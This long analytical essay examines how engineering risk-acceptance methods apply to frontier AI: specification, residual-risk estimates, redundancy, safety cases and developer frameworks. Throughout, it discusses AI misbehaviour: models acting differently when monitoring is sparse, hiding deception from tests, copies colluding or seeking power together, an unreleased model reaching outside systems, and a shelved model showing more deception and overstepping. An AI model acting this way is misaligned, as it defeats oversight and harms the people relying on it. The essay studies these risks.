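Engineers normally also want a realistic full-scale test before they trust a device. The solar probe's team had no way to test the sensor in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time.

Byrnes then imagines an AGI as capable as Jeff Bezos, whose owner tells it to make $250 billion by founding and running a company. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, no modern cloud-computing business existed, so nobody knew how to run one or could have written him a specification for it. The AGI would likewise be valuable because it would find tasks and methods that people hadn't imagined. It would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check. Error tolerances don't help here, because engineers can count errors only if they know what the right decision would have been.

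Byrnes still thinks developers need to do the engineering, because people may not get another chance once AGIs can spread around the world and entrench their own power. The solar probe's team, which had no second sensor, was in a similar position. He regards the practices on his list as the bare minimum for getting a new system right the first time in a new situation. The specification would presumably have to describe the AGI's motives instead of its actions, and he admits he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification. He also thinks AI companies lack the time and the culture for this work, and mostly don't want to do it.

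Both men want the discipline of other engineering fields, but Byrnes says nobody yet knows enough to apply it to AGI. His example is deliberately extreme. One commenter on his post pointed out that narrower systems can also be very useful, such as an AI that only writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Engineers can specify exactly what that system should produce. Byrnes worries that there is an enormous financial incentive to build systems whose tasks cannot be specified this way.

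### A refinery's standards

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. The reviewer, a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, describes how an oil company plots each danger on a grid by yearly likelihood and consequences. Well-run refineries routinely accept, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death from a single source. For accidents that could kill hundreds, they demand several layers of protection, and they don't begin an operation unless they can show it is safe enough.

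The reviewer then places human extinction on the grid. Historical records can't be used to estimate its likelihood because there are none, so the reviewer takes the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. The 5% figure is about 17,000 times the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Second World War, when he decided to leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million.

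The reviewer admits that the comparison is rough. The survey figure covers a whole field over an unstated period, while refineries assess one source of risk for one year, and the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. Even spread over 50 years, though, a 5% chance is about 1 in 1,000 a year for every person alive, ten times the limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets for a member of the public. The survey answers are the weaker part of the argument, because they are opinions about something that has never happened. Someone who accepts Achiam's figure of one in a million would put extinction in a very different part of the grid.

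A refinery's managers also expect to see the risk if they do nothing, the proposed measures, and the risk that would remain. The reviewer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. If the initial risk is 5%, the two measures would at best reduce it to 1 in 20,000, still about 17 times Compton's limit. The reviewer, writing before developers issued risk reports in 2026, knew of no leading AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its own residual risk.

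### Listing what must not happen

One commenter replied to Byrnes that people could specify only what an AI must never do, as the law does for human entrepreneurs, rather than everything it should do. Another recommended STPA because it also starts from unwanted outcomes.

Byrnes answers that an AGI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. For example, an AGI that may not spend more than £1 million at a time can make a thousand smaller payments. If the AGI obeys the spirit of the list, a single item, "Don't do bad things", could replace all 300 pages. Nobody knows how to make an AGI reliably obey either the letter or the spirit.

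The second half of this is too hasty, because human employees who mean well still use long compliance manuals when they can't always guess what their employer or the public would object to. A written list also gives auditors something to check. But Byrnes is right that the list doesn't make the AGI follow it, and a large enough distribution shift could undo whatever training did. He compares today's language models to a car that engineers have tested only on a warm, dry indoor track. The car may work 99.99% of the time there, but 10% of the time or never at high speed in cold rain. His evidence is that after years of work, nobody has built a language model that users can't "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring its rules).

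Prohibitions are more reliable when they don't depend on the AI's cooperation. One commenter proposed limits on the computing power and electricity an AI can use, and a switch, unconnected to any network, that cuts power to its data centre. Engineers can understand and test such a switch whatever the AI is doing, so new tasks don't weaken it much. It resembles the small, separate protection system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Somebody still has to recognise when to use it, and it doesn't stop an AI that has already copied itself to another building.

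### Learning from weaker systems

Engineers could also avoid specifying everything if mistakes were tolerable. AI improves in steps, so developers can release a modest system, see what goes wrong, fix it and then release a stronger one. OpenAI gives some support to this view in *How we think about safety and alignment*, where it says it no longer imagines AGI arriving as one sudden change.

The method depends on small failures that resemble the large ones. *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* (2022), an essay by a writer with some knowledge of oil and gas safety, describes a traditional rule of thumb that for every major workplace injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. A company that prevents the harmless accidents should also prevent some of the serious ones. The essay applies this to AI only by assuming that progress is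 slow and that early accidents kill some people but leave the survivors time to learn.

Byrnes thinks that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. Suppose physicists fear that a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere. They gain little safety by testing a bomb a tenth as big, then one a fifth as big, and continuing as long as nothing terrible happens. The analogy is fair if the physicists only record whether they survived each test. But if they also measured how quickly each fireball lost heat, and understood why, they could learn a great deal about the large bomb from the small tests.

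Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. Developers might also catch a weaker AI trying to seize power and learn from that. So both sides accept that experiments help, but they disagree about how much of what developers learn will apply to an AI that could succeed in seizing power.

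One reason to expect a poor transfer is that the AI's supervision changes along with its abilities. Suppose staff read every action an AI takes during 10,000 trial tasks and find no sabotage. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95% confident that the sabotage rate is below about one in 3,300 tasks. After release, the AI works so fast that staff can read only one action in a thousand. The limit from the trial doesn't apply if the AI behaves differently when staff are unlikely to read its actions.

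The MIRI reviewer describes how training could make this worse. Refinery engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden ones. A rarely used valve that has stuck open, for example, has no effect until an emergency, when someone needs it to close. Developers test an AI by giving it a reason to deceive them, and if it does, the failure is evident. Training the AI to pass those tests may make it more honest, or it may make it better at spotting tests and hiding what it does. Developers may not be able to tell which from the results alone.

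### Checking one AI with another

A company would run many copies of its AGI, which one commenter thought could help. If 99.9% of the copies behave well, the task becomes building a reliable system from unreliable parts, as engineers do with computers and societies do with police forces and courts.

Suppose a risky plan needs approval from three copies of an AI, and each copy wrongly approves a dangerous plan once in 1,000 cases. If they make their mistakes independently, all three approve a dangerous plan once in a billion cases. But the copies share the same training, so a plan that fools one may fool the rest. If one dangerous plan in 10,000 fools all three, they fail together about 100,000 times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent. Adding another hundred copies barely helps. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. One occurred at Fukushima, when sea water flooded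 the generators.

Human institutions partly avoid the problem because people differ in upbringing, interests and knowledge. A company could use models from several developers, but separately written programs also tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Distribution shift makes the problem worse, since a new kind of situation is new to every copy at once. Redundancy therefore protects well against random errors, but its value against a shared flaw depends on how often copies fail together. Neither Byrnes nor his commenters had a measurement of that rate.

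Copies of an AI could also fail together on purpose. Carlsmith distinguishes cases in which one AI could take over the world by itself, several could do so by coordinating, or several seek power separately within a short enough period that people can't recover. The last kind needs no communication, since a war or natural disaster could give many AIs the same opportunity at once, or one AI's attempt could prompt others to join in. Blocking private communication between AIs would therefore help less in these cases than against coordination. Carlsmith adds that people may need powerful AIs to guard against other powerful AIs, which gives AIs as a group more power.

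### Acceptable misalignment

These replies all leave some risk, so somebody has to decide whether to accept it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci et al., October 2026) proposes conditions for accepting it. The paper covers autonomous robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, and argues that nobody can align such a robot completely with human values.

One route would be to build a robot that makes genuine moral choices. This might require something like artificial consciousness, and a robot that chose its own values might not choose ours. The other route is to teach the robot a set of values, which raises four difficulties. Someone must have the authority to choose the values. A short list leaves too much to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts. Values change over time. And engineers may be unable to convey them with all their exceptions.

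This is a good argument that some people will always object to something a robot does. It is less convincing as a reason to expect disasters, because almost everyone agrees that robots shouldn't kill people, and a robot can avoid doing so without settling every moral dispute. Van Lier and colleagues also observe, more usefully, that even a very closely aligned robot might learn one intolerable habit. A high average alignment score therefore doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

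They compare the task to building a playground. Children will fall, so the builder keeps the climbing frames low, puts soft ground underneath and removes sharp edges. The council that owns it should also ask how often children fall, which ones get hurt and whether it could reasonably do more. From this the paper draws three conditions for accepting what remains:

- **Limited.** There must be credible limits to the harm. Besides likelihood and severity, the assessors consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm can be undone, what resources the robot has, and whether small harms could add up.
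- **Justified.** Somebody must be able to defend the decision in public, including who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress.
- **Modifiable.** The assessors must be able to change their judgement. Hotter summers, for example, have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to judge the systems' residual risk acceptable, but it doesn't fully specify how they should decide. The three conditions are an attempt to provide the missing guidance.

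Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in four stages. Developers first make the robot robust and give it an appearance that matches its abilities, so it should not have eyes that can't see, for example. Next, a group lists what could go wrong in the intended workplace, and may refuse the robot or change the surroundings to suit it. The group includes engineers, ethicists and people who know the workplace. The robot then works in an organisation such as a hospital or museum, where several people supervise it and identify which of its learned habits are acceptable. It may enter private homes only after this third stage, and may learn there only within the limits already set. Owners of specialised robots might need a licence, as owners of some exotic pets do, and a monitoring team could take a dangerous robot away.

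Van Lier and colleagues use the pet comparison to explain why they think this could work. A dog's owner can't predict its every move, but can anticipate a lot from its body, its past and its surroundings. The same is true of a robot with wheels and one gripper, but much less so of an AI that can write software, move money and hire people over the internet. The move from hospital to home is also a distribution shift, since a home has no trained staff watching. The plan relies on the learning limits still working there, and the paper doesn't explain how engineers would enforce them. They leave systems based on language models to future work.

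### Society as the laboratory

The staged introduction draws on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. His paper *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) starts from the dilemma that people can easily change a new technology before they know what it will do to society, but by the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it. He proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and holding it to standards adapted from medical research.

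Medical researchers ask each patient for consent. Van de Poel thinks this can't work for a technology that affects everyone. Besides the problem of individual vetoes, nobody can inform people about risks that are still unknown. He replaces individual consent with approval by democratic bodies, and adds protections so that a majority can't simply sacrifice a minority. His framework has 16 conditions. Several are easy to meet for a household robot and hard to meet for an AI that might escape human control:

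| Condition | Household robot | AI that could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop or change the experiment | A team removes the robot | Possible only until the AI can prevent it |
| They contain the risk | One home or hospital | The harm could reach everyone |
| They scale up in steps | Hospitals come before homes | The early steps may not resemble the last |
| Participants can withdraw | The owner returns the robot | Nobody can opt out |
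| They reverse the harm or compensate for it | Insurance pays for an injury | After extinction, nobody is left to compensate |

*The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article on biofuels that builds on this approach, says the notion of an experiment suggests that people can cancel it, adjust it or withdraw. By that standard, releasing an AI that nobody could recall would not be an experiment.

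A plan to correct mistakes later can fail if a mistake disables the means of correcting it. In November 1982, NASA sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander on Mars, to maintain its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

Van de Poel does not treat any condition as absolute, since stronger moral reasons can override it. He also warns against letting frightening but very unlikely scenarios distract from more ordinary problems. His example is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. The warning is reasonable for grey goo, but whether it applies to AI depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and Achiam and the MIRI reviewer disagree about that.

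### When a loss is final

If society accepts a 1% chance of disaster every year for 50 years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

| Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The same arithmetic applies to factory fires, but after a fire a company can rebuild, compensate the victims and make the next factory safer, none of which is possible after a final loss. A society also gets little warning from experience. If it runs a 1% yearly risk of such a loss, it has a 74% chance of getting through the first 30 years unharmed, and may conclude that it was safe all along.

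The total risk stays small only if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever suffering the loss is about 2%. If it falls by a tenth each year, the chance over 50 years is about 9.5%. The decision to accept the risk therefore has to be renewed each year, and whoever renews it needs evidence that the risk has fallen.

Van Lier and colleagues state that a low probability does not make catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every action. Carlsmith points out that anyone who drinks from a bottle of water makes an irreversible bet that it contains no deadly poison, and is right not to worry. Compton's limit is more workable because it allows an extremely small chance of irreversible loss. But the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate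 whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for an AGI's motives, so developers can't show that they meet such a limit even if they do.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for accepting much higher risks. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive would otherwise die and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

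A much simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows that whether to delay superintelligence depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise end death from disease and old age. On average, 80% of the people alive today would live to benefit. If developers wait ten years while 1% of people die each year, about 90% survive the wait. Waiting is better if the risk has fallen to 5% by then, because 86% of today's people would benefit on average, but worse if it has fallen only to 15%, because 77% would. The break-even point is a risk of about 11.5%. So even someone who cares only about people alive today should want a delay if safety research is making good progress, but nobody knows how fast it would go.

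The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient decides for themselves, while a company that builds superintelligence decides for billions of people who haven't agreed, and for any later generations. Some of those people are young and healthy, so they have more to lose than a patient who is already dying.

Another option is to make the worst failure recoverable. Carlsmith wants developers and governments to try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over the world, by keeping power widely spread and defences strong. This would eliminate one cause of irrecoverable loss, so nobody would have to estimate how likely a single AI would be to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith thinks this is harder to do for groups of AIs, and warns that people may not know when they first depend on an AI's good motives to stay alive.

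## Since 2023: how frontier AI developers judge the risk that remains

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, release new models several times a year, before anyone knows how to specify everything a model should do. Each time, they have to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI wrote most of its first policy for these decisions in December 2023, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have policies. The companies mostly set levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, rather than a maximum rate of disaster, as aviation regulators do.

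### Measuring ability instead of risk

Such a level is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two thresholds in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without a person |
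| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer | The model fully automates AI research |

OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches a High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches a Critical threshold needs such safeguards even during development.

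No AI model has caused harm on this scale, so companies have no accident rate to measure. To check a model against a threshold, they can instead give it a set of tasks and count how many it completes.

Thresholds based on a model's ability cover only one part of risk, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out in a review of the field. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in hospital software. It crosses the same threshold whether its developer gives it to 50 vetted security teams or to 100 million anonymous users, but the second release is far more dangerous. The risk also depends on how many people want to attack hospitals and how quickly hospitals repair their software, and no test of the model measures either.

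Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, separates these factors in a formula for the harm that follows from a system's failures:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity of that harm

Suppose an AI that handles a shop's refunds makes a wrong payment once in 1,000 requests. The shop's other checks stop 95% of the wrong payments, and the rest cost £40 each on average. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.05 × £40, or £0.002 per request, which is £2,000 per million requests. The AI's developer can estimate the error rate in its own tests, but the share of errors that the checks miss and the average loss depend on the shop. Srivastava adds that the formula leaves out harm that occurs without any failure, such as when a criminal uses a system that works perfectly.

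A test can also underestimate what a model can do, because testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on the model's ability. For example, if a company sets its threshold at 60% of a set of tasks and expects better tools to add up to ten percentage points after release, it should act when a model scores 50%. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin of this kind, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

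### Who decides, and by what test

At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards and the residual risk. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. OpenAI's top leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

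This process makes someone responsible for the risk, and that person has to consider reasons before accepting it. But the framework doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" with a number. One leader might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe harm while another might insist on one in a million, and both would be following the framework.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve less once a criminal can get the same help elsewhere.

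Ziosi and colleagues call this kind of comparison marginal risk and warn that it can hide a steady increase in risk. If each new model adds 10% to the danger, and each company compares its model only with its rivals' latest one, the danger roughly triples after 12 releases, although no single release looks much worse than the one before. European railways use a similar comparison, in which a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. That works better because the existing system has a known record and a competitor's carelessness doesn't lower the standard.

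Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also requires stricter safety and security standards as models become more capable. Ziosi and colleagues report that under the 2025 version, Anthropic weighs risks against benefits when it sets its standards for release, and that the policy calls for an "affirmative case" that certain risks are under control. In 2026 Anthropic also published risk reports that assess how much danger its models pose. That brings the company closer to the refinery practice that the MIRI reviewer described.

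Google DeepMind starts adding safeguards before a model reaches thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels. It added a further set of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, in April 2026. In a revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described a risk assessment that includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". An explicit determination is harder to avoid than a general promise to be careful, because someone has to take responsibility for it. But developers still need a standard for what counts as "acceptable", just as they do for "sufficiently minimize".

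The companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use thresholds to trigger particular safeguards, while Meta's 2025 framework calls for stopping development or withholding the model at some thresholds. An outsider therefore can't assume that two models at a "critical" level carry the same risk, or that their makers have taken the same precautions.

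### What governments ask for

Public rules leave much the same question open:

| Rule | What it asks for | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must judge the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
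| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers must set criteria for accepting risk, add a safety margin and give their reasons for releasing a model | Where to set the criteria and how large to make the margin |
| AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards institute | Organisations should identify, measure and manage risks, and keep monitoring after release | How much risk to tolerate, and the framework is voluntary |

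Article 9(5) applies to systems for sensitive uses, such as choosing whom to hire. A general-purpose model isn't automatically one of these systems, so the code of practice matters more to frontier developers. The article is stricter than ALARP in one respect, because its standard, "technically feasible", doesn't include cost.

The code allows developers to express risk in words, as a grid of likelihood and impact, or as a range of probabilities and losses. This flexibility is sensible when good numbers don't exist, but two companies could each report a "moderate" risk and have very different dangers in mind.

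In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how it meets the code and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Under the law the company must supply a standard, and OpenAI supplied the one it had already written. In aviation, by contrast, the American regulator sets one figure for every manufacturer.

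A rule that starts at public release can also come too late, because companies often use their most advanced models internally first. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around its overseers.

### Adding up the risks

Article 9(5) requires a judgement about the overall residual risk, but developers mostly judge each area of risk separately. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster from its model in each of four areas. If these risks are independent, the total is about 1 in 250. If ten companies do the same, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 1 in 25, even though every company passes its own checks.

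Engineers in other industries routinely add up risks, sometimes giving more weight to the worst ones. They may also let a reduction in one risk compensate for an increase in another. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that these methods carry over easily to AI. A general-purpose model might help someone build a weapon, commit fraud, discriminate against job applicants or spread false claims, and no common unit measures all four harms. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should block an otherwise very safe model.

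A developer could at least add up the chances of events that would kill large numbers of people, and judge privacy and discrimination separately so that nobody has to decide how many privacy violations equal a death. The developer would still have to write down probabilities, and many of those would be little better than guesses.

The risks also interact. OpenAI points out that a model that has strong hacking skills and can act alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring. That would weaken OpenAI's ability to track every other risk, so adding up the separate risks would underestimate the total.

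The review by Ziosi and colleagues identifies who would have to work on each problem but doesn't propose solutions. For acceptance criteria, those named include people who might be harmed, but none of the company procedures described above gives them a vote.

### A safety case for a model

British nuclear regulators introduced safety cases in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. The evidence might be that the model failed all 50 test attacks. The developer must then argue that the model would also fail in the real world, perhaps because the tests were easier than a real attack and the testers tried hard to help the model succeed.

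The argument linking evidence to a safety claim is easy to neglect. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by the University of York safety researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan, criticises a published template for AI safety cases that moves straight from test results to the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without the reasoning in between, a reader can challenge only the test scores.

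Feakins and colleagues also work through a chain of risk reduction for a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

1. The model learns about relevant topics from its training data. There is too much data to remove all of this material, so the developer can't eliminate the hazard.
2. The developer trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still succeed.
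3. The developer then trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, which reduces the number of successful requests further.
4. The owner of the risk decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it.

In their example, the owner accepts that the second step may have the side effect of making the model more likely to flatter its users. The owner also has to accept the dangerous requests that still succeed, which matter much more.

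For example, suppose the model would answer every dangerous request if it had no safeguards, the second step stops 95% of them, and the third stops 90% of the rest. One request in 200 then succeeds. That might be a good result if each person asked only once, but someone who makes 200 different attempts, each with an independent 1 in 200 chance, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also needs a way to notice people who keep trying.

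The paper's other example has a similar problem. OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported that training had cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remaining cases could be the residual risk the developer accepts. But whoever accepts that risk would first need to know what the model does in those cases, which could range from harmless lies to sabotage, and whether it behaves better when it suspects it is being tested.

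Their treatment of extinction is less convincing. They note that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing it, the severity "would appear to be infinite", and they suggest that ALARP eases the problem. But if the severity were infinite, no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate, so the developer could never stop adding safeguards. A finite value would limit the spending required, but the limit would be high. At the British value of £2,264,000 for a workplace death, removing a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people is worth about £18 billion, before applying any disproportion factor.

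### Safe by design, or safe because the tests found nothing

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise AI developers for writing safety cases too late. Aircraft makers argue that an engine is safe by citing both its test results and the design decisions that made failures less likely, and they keep updating the argument until the engine goes out of service. Published proposals for AI, by contrast, focus mostly on whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour just before release.

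A developer could reduce the danger earlier, for example by removing some of the dangerous material from the training data. This resembles Kletz's advice to keep less flammable liquid in the plant instead of adding more alarms. OpenAI has since begun to examine the training stage too, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026).

Lee and colleagues explain why the comparison with engines is limited. An engine has a specification, and its makers know roughly how its parts can fail. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and its behaviour can change with the wording of a request. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when the model changes. An AI safety case therefore has to be revised more often, and it depends more on tests than an engineer would like.

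Some critics would drop safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks they make people reason worse and wants companies to publish risk reports instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development. That is true of good ones, but someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe has a reason to look harder for reassuring evidence, while the writer of a risk report can conclude that the danger is high.

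Another worry is that nobody will understand the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. That is no longer a safe assumption if an AI can write a fluent one in minutes. They propose that whoever approves a release should have to explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and list what they do not understand.

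They tried this on an imaginary company that wanted an AI to write software for robots working alongside people. The exercise led them to improve the safety argument, but they did not test any real decision-makers. They also found that such a company would need a safety case for the AI model as a component, which frontier developers don't currently supply. Without one, the company has to guess how reliable its most complicated part is.

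### Three layers that fail together

Developers usually rely on several safeguards at once. OpenAI's framework describes three ways to stop people from misusing a model: the model can refuse dangerous requests, monitors can catch any it answers, and the company can limit access to people it trusts.

If each of three layers fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100).

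Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three. That cause occurs 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of the time, or once in 2,000. The chance that the other failures coincide is 0.0095³, which is less than one in a million and hardly affects the total. The combined safeguards therefore fail about 500 times as often as in the first calculation.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all three layers fail |
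|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 5% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | About 1 in 500 |

A developer gains far more from adding one safeguard that doesn't share the existing layers' weakness than from adding several that do. A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 1 in 2,000, while one that the shared cause doesn't affect, and that also fails one time in 100, would improve it to about 1 in 200,000.

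Safeguards can fail together for many reasons. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, wording that confuses one may confuse the other. A criminal using an account stolen from a trusted laboratory passes the access check, and the monitor may then classify their requests as legitimate research. A model could also defeat several layers deliberately, and OpenAI is studying whether models might sabotage safeguards or collude with the models that oversee them.

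Developers rarely know how much of the layers' failure risk is shared. If they know only that each layer fails one time in 100, the chance that all three fail together could be anything from zero to 1 in 100. Srivastava argues that anyone who multiplies such probabilities must disclose failures with a shared cause, and should count a safeguard only if it works under realistic failure conditions. For a monitor, this means testing it on requests that have already got past the model, since those are the ones it must catch.

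Developers can test the whole arrangement, but showing a lower failure rate takes more trials. By the 3/n rule, 6,000 trials without a joint failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take 3 million. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those tested, and a determined attacker will look for a different one.

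### OpenAI pauses and shelves models

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical hacking ability, its strictest threshold. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some work and slowed the model's development. OpenAI kept a safety margin by acting before it had proof that Astra had reached the threshold.

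On 18 August OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber tests. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models reached real organisations during tests. These incidents happened before release, so a safety case for release alone would not have covered them.

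OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models as they work. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they take the safer action and stop the process that caused it. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the work needs, a substantial increase for a company short of chips and time. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that its requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see".

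On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for the model's release. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about that version, had already pointed out that it did not yet specify the responses to Critical thresholds.

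OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the rules before any model reached that level. In August it was still preparing the new version. The threshold therefore worked as a warning, and the pause shows that OpenAI was willing to give something up in response. But the company was deciding what would count as safe enough while it had a valuable model waiting, which is when the pressure to choose an easy standard is greatest.

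Later in September, OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) mentions more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The Critical rating was about Astra's capabilities, but this decision was about the model's behaviour, so a company that looked only at capability thresholds might have released it.

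OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Its decision to shelve a model is good evidence that its internal standards can stop a product, but weaker evidence that they are high enough, because outsiders don't know how close the model came to passing. OpenAI also wants international agreement on when development should slow or stop, which would reduce the disadvantage to a company that pauses while its rivals continue.

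### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

In its risk report, Anthropic judged that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this judgement in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

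In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

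The risk is low mainly because the model's abilities are limited, and a company could lose that protection by improving its models. If a model can't carry out a complicated plan without getting caught, its motives make little difference to the risk. A more capable successor might succeed, and Anthropic would then need to rely on evidence about alignment and monitoring, which METR found inadequate.

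Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. METR judged in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much progress was accelerating. Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It cited "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than what it had observed from current models. If that expectation is correct, the company may have little time to produce better evidence.
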